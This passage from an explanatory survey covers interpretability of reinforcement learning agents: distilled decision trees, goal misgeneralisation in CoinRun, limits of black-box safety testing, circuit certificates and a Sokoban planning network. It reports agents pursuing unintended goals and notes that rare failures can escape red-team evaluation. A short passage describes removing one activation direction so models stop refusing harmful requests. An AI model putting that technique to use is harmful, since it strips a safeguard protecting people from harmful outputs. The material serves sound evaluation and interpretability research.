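In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the border states and fitted the copies to every state the agent visited in its recorded episodes. On the two Atari games, the decision trees now scored about as much as the agents they copied. The results were much more uneven on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently. The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of its agent's, for agents trained with three standard algorithms.

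| Agent's training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet the logistic regression earned more than four times as much as the tree and almost twice as much as the agent itself. This is the clearest of these examples because both copies are of the same agent on the same task.

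Linear regression fails because it treats the action labels as quantities. The four actions are labeled 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine, so a state that falls halfway between "left" and "right" comes out as 2 and fires the main engine.

*ReShap* also contains an example of perfect but uninformative fidelity. On both Atari games, the A2C agent took the same action at every step. The copied tree is a single leaf that always picks that action, so it agrees with the agent every time. A fidelity score needs a baseline like the one for the maze-solving mouse, which is how often always guessing the agent's most common action would be right.

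Qian and colleagues then tested whether people could use such a tree. They gave 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and the relevant numbers for four game states, asked which action followed, and had them rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Answers were marked against the tree's action rather than the agent's, so a participant could get every question right about a tree that often disagrees with the agent. The tree tests unnamed numbers rather than referring to ghosts or pellets, so following it mostly means comparing numbers with thresholds. The four test questions also use features 2, 4 and 12, which belong to the tree in the earlier SILVER study, while the path that *ReShap* traces through its own tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, so the participants may have been reading the older tree.

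A copy can earn the same return as the original and still differ from it in a way that matters. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network into a decision tree. The network balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuously variable force. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree a ready-made feature that combines the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. The resulting tree, at most seven questions deep, kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did.

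The two controllers behave quite differently, however. The network adjusts its force smoothly and holds the pole nearly still. The tree can apply only a limited set of forces, so it keeps switching direction while the pole rocks back and forth. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could wear out a real machine. The reward counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up, so the return did not measure this switching.

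### Replacing the agent or studying it

None of these scores suits every purpose. Bewley's distinction between replacing a network and studying it comes from Zhou, who separated extracting rules *using* a network from extracting rules *for* a network. Bewley wants researchers to decide which they are doing before they start, and to choose return or fidelity accordingly.

A network can supply examples and advice to train its replacement, and its owner can discard it afterwards. But a copy made for studying the network should not outperform it, because a copy that does is missing weaknesses that the examiner needs to see. The logistic regression that nearly doubled the DQN agent's return on Lunar Lander is therefore a promising replacement, but it would mislead someone using it to study the agent.

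By this standard, several studies have mixed up their goals. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues set out to explain trained agents but treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. Bewley also criticises the driving study, which he co-wrote, because it fitted trees for fidelity and then judged them partly by their crashes.

Bewley's view that someone studying an agent shouldn't even consider letting the copy play seems too strict. If a copy with 99.9% fidelity keeps crashing where the agent doesn't, the examiner can use the crashes to find the rare disagreements that matter, then look at what the agent does in those states. The return is useful here for finding faults in the copy, even though it would be a bad target to optimise.

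### Rudin's case for replacement

Some researchers think that, for high-stakes decisions, only replacing the black box with a readable model is defensible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a readable copy of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, one could use the copy and drop the original. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether the account of their own decision is wrong.

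Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

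Sieusahai and Guzdial tried to check for this problem in their Atari agents. They altered the on-screen objects that most influenced the copy's predictions, chose the alterations that changed its prediction the most, and showed the altered states to the agent. The agent changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests that the copy and the agent respond to some of the same things. But the 72% is hard to interpret because they don't report how often equally large changes to unimportant objects would have changed the agent's action.

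Rudin's other main argument is that an interpretable model can often replace a black box without losing accuracy. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately. With that many entries, if people mistype just 1% of them, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

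Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when outcomes are noisy, a complicated model tends to fit the noise, so it does worse on new cases and the modeller has to fall back on simpler ones. Many different models then perform about equally well, and at least some of them are likely to be readable. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists bail, parole, healthcare and lending among the areas where this applies. The argument doesn't carry over to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the correct label is certain. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language.

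Rudin's argument does not cover most of the agents discussed so far. In Pong, a good move depends almost entirely on what is on the screen, and the hard part is extracting that information from the pixels. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a readable policy that plays as well as a network, and researchers have to try building one to find out whether it exists.

### Can readable policies play as well?

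One reply to Rudin is that many agents have no readable alternative. Copied trees and rules give this some support, since ORCAID's model of the Half Cheetah robot was too large to read and still earned less reward than the network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains readable programs to schedule jobs, describes the same trade-off, with deeper programs being more capable but large ones being hard for people to understand.

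The reply has become weaker in 2026, because language models can now write policies as ordinary code. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write a short Python program for each of six Atari games, watch it play, and revise it up to 20 times. The finished program plays without the language model. The programs outscored networks trained with PPO for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lost to them on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The scores are for the best episode in each run, which favors a method whose revisions often make the program worse.

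The Pong program shows how readable such a policy can be. An early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, kept arriving late, and scored −8. The revised version aims at

predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

and holds still when the paddle is within 4 pixels of that target, instead of 8 as before. It scored +18 out of a possible 21. Anyone can follow that rule and work out when it will fail, for example when the ball is about to bounce off a wall.

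However, separate software identifies the objects on the screen and gives the program their positions, sizes and speeds, so the hard visual work happens before the readable policy runs. For simulated robots, the language model writes only a list of meaningful quantities, such as a joint's angle or a regular rhythm. An automatic search then finds a table of weights that turns these quantities into forces, and this table is harder to read than the Pong rule.

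In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) went further by giving a coding agent the environment's source code. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, studied the rules, wrote a policy and, where it could, tested and improved it. Across benchmarks that include StarCraft battles, grid puzzles and simulated control, these programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning and needed much less experience. On some tasks the agent needed no trial runs.

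Code can also replace a language model in choosing every move. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the small model Gemini-2.5-Flash write complete policies in code for 16 one-player text games. These programs earned a higher average reward than the larger models Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2-High earned by playing the games directly.

So a readable program may perform as well as a learned agent at games or simulated control, and anyone who wants to deploy such an agent should first ask a coding model to write one. It still seems reasonable to assume that no readable program can match agents that must interpret raw images, and none of these results covers agents that browse arbitrary websites or write software. A policy written as code can also be as hard to understand as a decision tree with thousands of leaves. The coding models wrote these policies from scratch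 instead of copying them from the networks they outscored, so reading the policies doesn't explain how those networks play.

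## What behaviour leaves undetermined about mechanism

Two agents can make the same move in every recorded situation through different mechanisms. A surrogate fitted to those records would be the same for both agents, and its fidelity could be 100%. The records lack *identifiability*, the property that the available evidence singles out one explanation.

### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play the game from the screen image. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

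Two agents could play these levels perfectly, one by heading for the coin and the other by running right and ignoring the coin. Both would clear the same obstacles, end up at the coin and earn the same return. A decision tree that copies every move of the coin-seeker would also copy every move of the runner. Recording a million more levels wouldn't help tell the agents apart, because the coin would be at the right in all of them.

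Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly. Their agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so this was goal misgeneralisation, as with the maze-solving mouse that went to the empty corner.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall rather than just running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept heading right. This test used only behaviour, and it worked because the two explanations predict different moves once the wall is permeable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on mechanisms should make more use of behavioural evidence, including odd behaviour in edge cases and how systems break down.

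Success rates are less informative. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a dummy that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The gap could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from an interest in coins.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it elsewhere. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could collect coins anywhere.

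Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) why a few unusual levels may not be enough. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce return. Suppose such levels make up 1% of training and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 of return on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it could easily produce this one.

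Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's return is currently furthest below the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more levels with the cheese away from its usual corner. In theory, a policy that is close to optimal by this measure can't lose much in any mix of levels the simulator can produce. In their experiments, the method made wrong goals less common but didn't always prevent them. It needs a simulator that can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from wrong ones, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

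### Many goals fit the same policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even optimal behaviour determines the rewards only up to an adjustment that depends on the state. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we add 1.8 to the mouse's reward for entering a certain square and subtract 2 from its reward for the next move. At the moment of entry, that subtraction is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the two changes cancel and the best policy stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether its rewards included them.

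*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally, which makes the problem much worse. It describes an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner meets this condition, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

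Suppose we know the mouse's move in all 600 states of the small board, and it always takes a shortest path to the cheese. All of these descriptions fit:

- It wants the cheese and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the cheese and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed list of moves.
- It wants to make exactly these moves and never looks beyond the next one.

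These descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so moving the cheese can't distinguish them the way moving the coin distinguishes the two CoinRun agents. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual response, picking the simplest explanation, doesn't work either. Describing the mouse as following a fixed list, or as wanting exactly the moves it makes, takes little more than describing the policy itself, so these odd descriptions are among the simplest. The description in which the mouse hates cheese and plans badly is about as simple as the one in which it likes cheese and plans well, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

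This argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language in which to measure simplicity, a term with no settled definition. Still, two minus signs would probably add little complexity in any sensible language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions about the agent's goals or its planning that behaviour alone can't supply.

The proof was written about human preferences, but it applies to any policy. An examiner can also look inside a trained network, which rules out some descriptions. For example, a network that compares several routes before it moves isn't following a fixed list. The reversed description is harder to exclude. If the network computes a number for each route and takes the route with the highest number, we can call that number a benefit it seeks or a harm it fails to avoid, and we can't determine by measurement which label is correct. Claims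 about what a language-model agent wants face the same difficulty.

### What a clean test record guarantees

Black-box tests can still support a firm claim about how often an agent fails, whatever goes on inside it. Suppose it fails in a share p of episodes and we run n independent episodes. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

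After n episodes without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred such episodes give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The same rule gives the 150,000 test states required to establish a fidelity of 99.998%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect.

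A small test can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a language model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. A benchmark of 313 prompts would find no harmful answers 73% of the time. A small test can still support a weaker claim. By the calculation in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that a simulated robot's failure rate is below 5%.

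The bound covers only the mix of situations tested. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates for AI agents rest on assumptions about how test results carry over to other conditions, and that audits don't test these assumptions. If a CoinRun agent gets the coin in 3,000 levels out of 3,000, its failure rate is below 0.1% for levels with the coin at the right. The agent in the 2023 study missed the coin in 41% of levels when the coin could be elsewhere.

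### Two networks with the same outputs

In CoinRun, a better choice of level reveals the difference. But in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two tiny networks that a whole class of behavioural tests can't distinguish. Each has four on-off units that update simultaneously.

In the looped network, every unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units err randomly, following this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a chain with no feedback. Its first unit turns on or off at random with equal probability at every update, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it with a probability of 0.697. In both networks, the experimenter sets the first unit as the input and waits for two updates. The experimenter then reads the output from the first unit in the looped network and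 from the third in the chain.

To see why the outputs match, write "on" as −1 and "off" as +1. Each unit in the looped network then computes the product of the other three. After two updates, the output is a product in which the input appears three times and every other starting value appears twice. Since (−1)² and 1² are both 1, only the input and the random errors remain. A unit that is right with probability p shrinks the average signal by a factor of 2p − 1, so the four units together shrink it by

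$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155$

In the chain, the signal passes through two copying steps. Each multiplies it by 0.394, and 0.394² is also about 0.155. So in both networks the output equals the input (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%, of the time, whatever states the other units started in.

The outputs match only at this delay. They differ after one update or three, so an examiner who can choose when to read them can tell the networks apart from the outside. But He and colleagues also prove that for any looped network and any delay, some larger network without loops gives the same outputs at that delay.

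### How many experiments a claim needs

He and colleagues asked when experiments can settle a claim about mechanism. One claim they used as a test was that a network's parts are integrated to some degree, according to a measure from a theory of consciousness. The looped network scores above zero on this measure, and the chain scores zero.

Let θ be the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each possible experiment a has a distribution of outcomes under each of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how strongly an average trial favours θ over θ′. The *information distance* is

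$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w} \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a)$

where $w_a$ is the share of trials the experimenter spends on experiment a. The experimenter chooses these shares to get as much evidence as possible against whichever false mechanism is hardest to exclude.

A *certificate* is a rule that may stop the experiment at any point and assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of doing so if the claim is false. If a rule is sure to assert the true claim eventually, the average number of trials it needs is at least

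$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$

With α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.0, so an information distance of 0.1 requires at least 30 trials on average, and a distance of 0.001 requires about 3,000. He and colleagues prove that, as α shrinks, an experimenter who starts knowing nothing about the mechanism can bring the ratio of the average number of trials to this minimum arbitrarily close to 1.

The looped network and the chain have the same outcome probabilities in experiments that only set the input and read the output after two updates, so D* is zero. A rule that wrongly asserts integration at most 5% of the time will therefore also correctly assert it at most 5% of the time, no matter how many trials it uses.

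Recording one internal unit can distinguish the chain from the looped network. After the first update, the chain's second unit has copied unit 1, while the looped network's second unit depends on units 1, 3 and 4. If units 3 and 4 start in different states, the two networks push their second units in opposite directions. Even with a sensor that misreads a tenth of trials, recording the second unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four. These figures are for choosing between two known networks, and excluding every other unintegrated mechanism could take many more trials.

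Partial access to a network's internals can leave its mechanism undetermined, just as behaviour can. In a five-unit network with two units hidden, recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the hidden units' shrinking factors. Factors of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the recordings run. An intervention that sets the value of one hidden unit can distinguish the two cases.

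### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues next trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units encoded the answer, they ran a network on the first three digits of one sequence and, separately, on three digits from a "donor" sequence. They then copied some of the hidden units' values from the donor run into the original run and continued it on the remaining digits.

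For example, 100 followed by 010 contains two ones, so the answer is "even". With 110 as the donor, the answer should become "odd". If the network then answers "odd", the copied units carried the information. The circuit size is the smallest number of copied units that produces the expected change more than 90% of the time. It was two in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The same test on six versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model, used unfinished sentences about two people. One says that Mary and John go to a store, then breaks off as John gives someone a drink. The correct continuation is the name that isn't repeated, Mary. This time the researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Each model has 144 heads. OpenAI's original model needed three, while the other five, which shared a training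 recipe and differed only in their random seed, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

If the threshold rises from 90% to 95%, two of the five models need three heads and the others still need two. The five models may be more alike in mechanism than these counts suggest. The success rates of their best pairs range from 90.5% to 97.5%, and the 95% threshold happens to fall within that range. In four of the five models, the best pair also comes from the same two layers. One model went from two heads to three and back during training, as its best pair slipped from 95.8% to 93.7% and later recovered. OpenAI's model differs from these five more clearly, since its best pair works only 46.6% of the time.

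### Audits of larger models

The remaining experiments tested claims about seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues used a search to propose small sets of heads and a pilot to estimate how often each set worked. They registered every claim and the resources it was predicted to require before running the audit, which used a fresh pair of prompts for each trial.

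The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The three failures all came from the smallest model at a threshold of 98%. The sets tested most often there succeeded about 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, and 200,000 interventions weren't enough to show that the true rate was above 98%.

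Close calls are expensive because of how D* behaves. For the claim that some set of components succeeds more often than a threshold τ, when the best set succeeds at rate μ,

$D^* = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$

With μ = 0.94 and τ = 0.90, D* is about 0.0102, so the minimum is 3.0/0.0102, or about 293 interventions. In simulated audits of one of the recurrent networks, the median was about 1,280. With μ = 0.91, the minimum rises to about 5,230 and the median to 22,500. When the gap between μ and τ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

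The usual shortcut is to measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the result as exact. In the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues found that when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut accepted false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### What a certificate covers

One of the certified claims concerns how the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 recalls capitals. It says that for some set of at most two heads, swapping their outputs at the last token for those from a prompt about another country makes the model prefer that country's capital more than 90% of the time. This rate is for prompts from the generator the researchers used. Another certificate shows that no single head is enough, so the circuit size is exactly two. The 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions need exactly three heads, although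 all three models are at least 99.9% accurate.

The certificate doesn't show what the heads compute, how the information reached them, whether the same heads matter for differently worded prompts, or whether another set would also work. In GPT-2 small, the three heads belong to one group in an earlier, fuller account of how the model solves the name task. The count leaves out the later heads that copy the name into the answer. Separately, several explanations may fit the same internals even with full access to them.

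The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so the guarantee alone would allow about 11 false certificates if all 223 claims were false. There are probably far fewer, because He and colleagues retested every certified set on fresh prompts and all of them cleared their thresholds, though a few only narrowly.

They also certified claims about refusal. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to show that removing one direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of such requests before the change and at most 1.4% afterwards. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so the figures don't show how harmful or useful the answers were. The result shows that refusal depends on this direction, but not how the model recognises a harmful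 request.

### When only the behaviour matters

If two agents behave well and act alike in every situation they will ever meet, someone deciding whether to use one doesn't need to know how their mechanisms differ. An owner who only reads a network's outputs after two updates doesn't need to know whether it has loops. The mouse that likes cheese and the mouse that hates cheese but plans backwards will always make the same moves, unless somebody retrains them or improves their planning.

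The reply fails when two agents agree only in the situations that someone has tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers agents that fail under a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If the condition comes up in a share ε of random tests, it takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a condition that comes up once in 10,000 tests, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 tests. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that it hasn't come up. Until it does, an agent that always fails under this condition looks the same as one that never does, and no analysis of the outputs can tell them apart.

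An examiner who suspects a particular condition can test it directly. The flaw in the CoinRun agent was easy to find once somebody thought of moving the coin. Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to test. Knowing the mechanism could help by showing which features of a situation affect the agent's choice, and so which ones to vary. But this help isn't automatic. Srivastava's guarantee for white-box testing, for instance, assumes the examiner already has a probe that can detect the dangerous condition from the agent's internals.

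Internal evidence can also mislead if it comes from the wrong part of the agent. The CoinRun agent has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone relying on these estimates would have rightly suspected that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but would also have expected it to stay at the permeable wall, where the estimates peaked. The agent instead ran straight through the wall.

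## A learned agent taken apart: the Sokoban network

An account of an agent's internals has to trace the calculation all the way from the observation to the move, or a part like the CoinRun agent's critic can mislead researchers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) came closer to this than most work on trained agents. They studied a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and worked out, largely from its weights, how it plans a route for each box.

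### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to push boxes onto target squares. It can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level impossible to finish. These levels have 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move. It earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and earns 10 for finishing the level. An agent that finishes in 50 moves without pushing any box off a target collects 4 + 10 − 5 = 9 points.

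The network learned by trial and error over two billion moves, on 900,000 levels. It has no built-in planner, meaning a program that tries out sequences of moves on a model of the game before choosing one. But it behaves as if it plans. Guez and colleagues, who introduced this type of network in 2019, found that it solved more levels if it processed the opening position several times before its first move. Six extra passes raise the success rate by 4.7%.

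The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, for 96 in total. As in the maze network, a channel is a grid of numbers, here with one number for each square of the board. These numbers carry over between passes and between moves, so the network has a memory. It updates them with kernels, which are small tables of weights used to calculate a square's new number from the current numbers on that square and its neighbours. The same kernel applies to every square, so an explanation of what a kernel does holds for the whole board and for every level.

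### How a route takes shape

Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the channels store future moves, and they call these *path channels*. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. Some channels use strongly negative numbers instead. A planned route is a trail of these numbers, which can run through several channels. For example, the route "down two squares, then right three" appears as two marked squares in a "down" channel, followed by three in a "right" channel.

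| Group | Channels | What the numbers mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares where the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Future moves in several directions at once |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes also boxes or the agent |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
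| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To show how the network chooses a route, the researchers built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down.

Planning starts at both the box and the target. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets in the picture of the board. Near the box, they raise the numbers in the "down" and "right" channels on the squares ahead of it. Near the target, they work backward. A box can enter this target from above or from the left, so the kernels raise "down" on the squares above it and "right" on the squares to its left.

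Other kernels then lengthen these trails one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. One set extends a trail straight ahead within its channel, and another turns it by passing it to a channel for a different direction. The turning kernels are weaker, so a trail tends to turn only where it can't go straight. In the two-route level, the trail running down from the box meets the one running left from the target to complete one route, and the other two trails complete the other.

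Negative numbers at walls, at targets and beside boxes stop the trails from running too far. They also remove dead ends. In a separate 20 by 20 level, the trail growing backwards from the target goes straight through a junction, turns later and runs into a wall. The negative number at the wall then spreads back along the trail, because the kernels that extend a trail work just as well on negative numbers. This weakens the trail until the turn at the junction becomes the stronger option, and the new trail joins the one from the box. When the researchers made the negative numbers near that wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

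Neither route in the two-route level is a dead end, so the network has to choose between them. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels both start with high values. The kernels connecting these channels have negative weights, so each value lowers the other and a small lead grows quickly. Within the first two moves, "down" wins and the other route fades. When the researchers set the connecting kernels to zero, both routes remained active.

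The network then converts the box's route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the agent-movement channels copy the "down" trail shifted up by one square. They also use their own extension kernels to find a path from the agent to the box. Four of the next-action channels pick out the entry on the agent's current square, and the other four spread it across the whole grid, where the final stage of the network reads it. After the move, the new picture shows the agent and any box it pushed in their new positions, which cancels the entry the agent has just carried out.

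Sometimes a plan needs two different moves from the same square at different times. The network holds the earlier move in short-term channels and the later one in long-term channels. The earlier move suppresses the later one in the short-term channels until the agent has made it, and then the later one transfers to the short-term channels.

### Tests of the account

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance more than erasing the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues removed what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier moves, and the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so group size doesn't explain most of the difference.

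They also edited the channels to make the agent move in a direction it would not otherwise have chosen. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method that used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from the activations.

| What the researchers edited | How often the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
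| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5% at best, 49.3% on average |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7% at best, 7.1% on average |

We learn little about planning from the two highest figures, because their channels come just before the final stage and hold a decision the network has already made. The 86.3% for box movement is more informative, since those channels hold the route itself. The agent-movement channels probably score lower because the box-movement channels still contain the original plan when the agent is about to push a box.

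To test the account of dead ends, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They note that negative numbers in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as settling the competition between directions. That is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for pruning is still much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

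Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, have between 28 and 36 planning channels, compared with 38 in the original network by the count used for this comparison. All of them developed kernels that extend trails forwards and backwards, and most developed the same competition between directions. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on one particular training run, at least for this design.

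The account also helped the researchers repair a failure. On a 40 by 40 version of the dead-end level, trails faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network couldn't finish. If weak extension kernels cause the fading, strengthening them should help. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 extended the trails enough for the network to solve the level. A factor of 1.2 was enough for zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. These results apply only to the planning layers, because the network's final stage can't process boards that aren't 10 by 10. For larger boards, the researchers replaced that stage with a probe that reads the next move from the last layer and matches the original stage 77.9% of the time.

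### Probes and directly read channels

Researchers had already used probes to find plans in this type of network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network of the same design. For each square, one kind of probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. A second kind did the same for the agent's own steps. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these seemed to grow from both ends. The probes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

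To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. The agent took the longer walk in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. It pushed a box the longer way in 56% to 81%. Directions from untrained probes worked at most about a third of the time.

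Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar probes on the network that the later study took apart. On difficult levels, their box probe worked far better than their agent probe. Bush and colleagues found the reverse, and the choice of levels may explain the difference. The levels that Bush and colleagues used for the agent probe offered two routes to the same boxes, so only the agent's own route could change. In hard levels, the agent's steps depend mostly on where the boxes have to go.

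The best-case figures for these probes count an edit as successful if the agent could be steered in at least one of the three alternative directions without an obvious deadlock. For boxes, the directly read channels score 86.3%, which is only slightly above the probes' best case of 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error, but far above their average of 49.3%. For the agent's own moves, the channels score clearly higher than both the probes' best case and their average.

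A probe combines any activations that help it predict a future move, including ones that are only correlated with the plan. It also can't show how the network forms the plan. With probes, Bush and colleagues could watch routes grow from both ends, but finding the weights that cause this growth required analyzing the kernels.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to look for a separate value for each plan, and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. Later work revised this conclusion. According to the later account, the numbers that store a route also serve as its value, because stronger trails suppress weaker ones, so there was no separate value for a probe to find.

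### What the account leaves out

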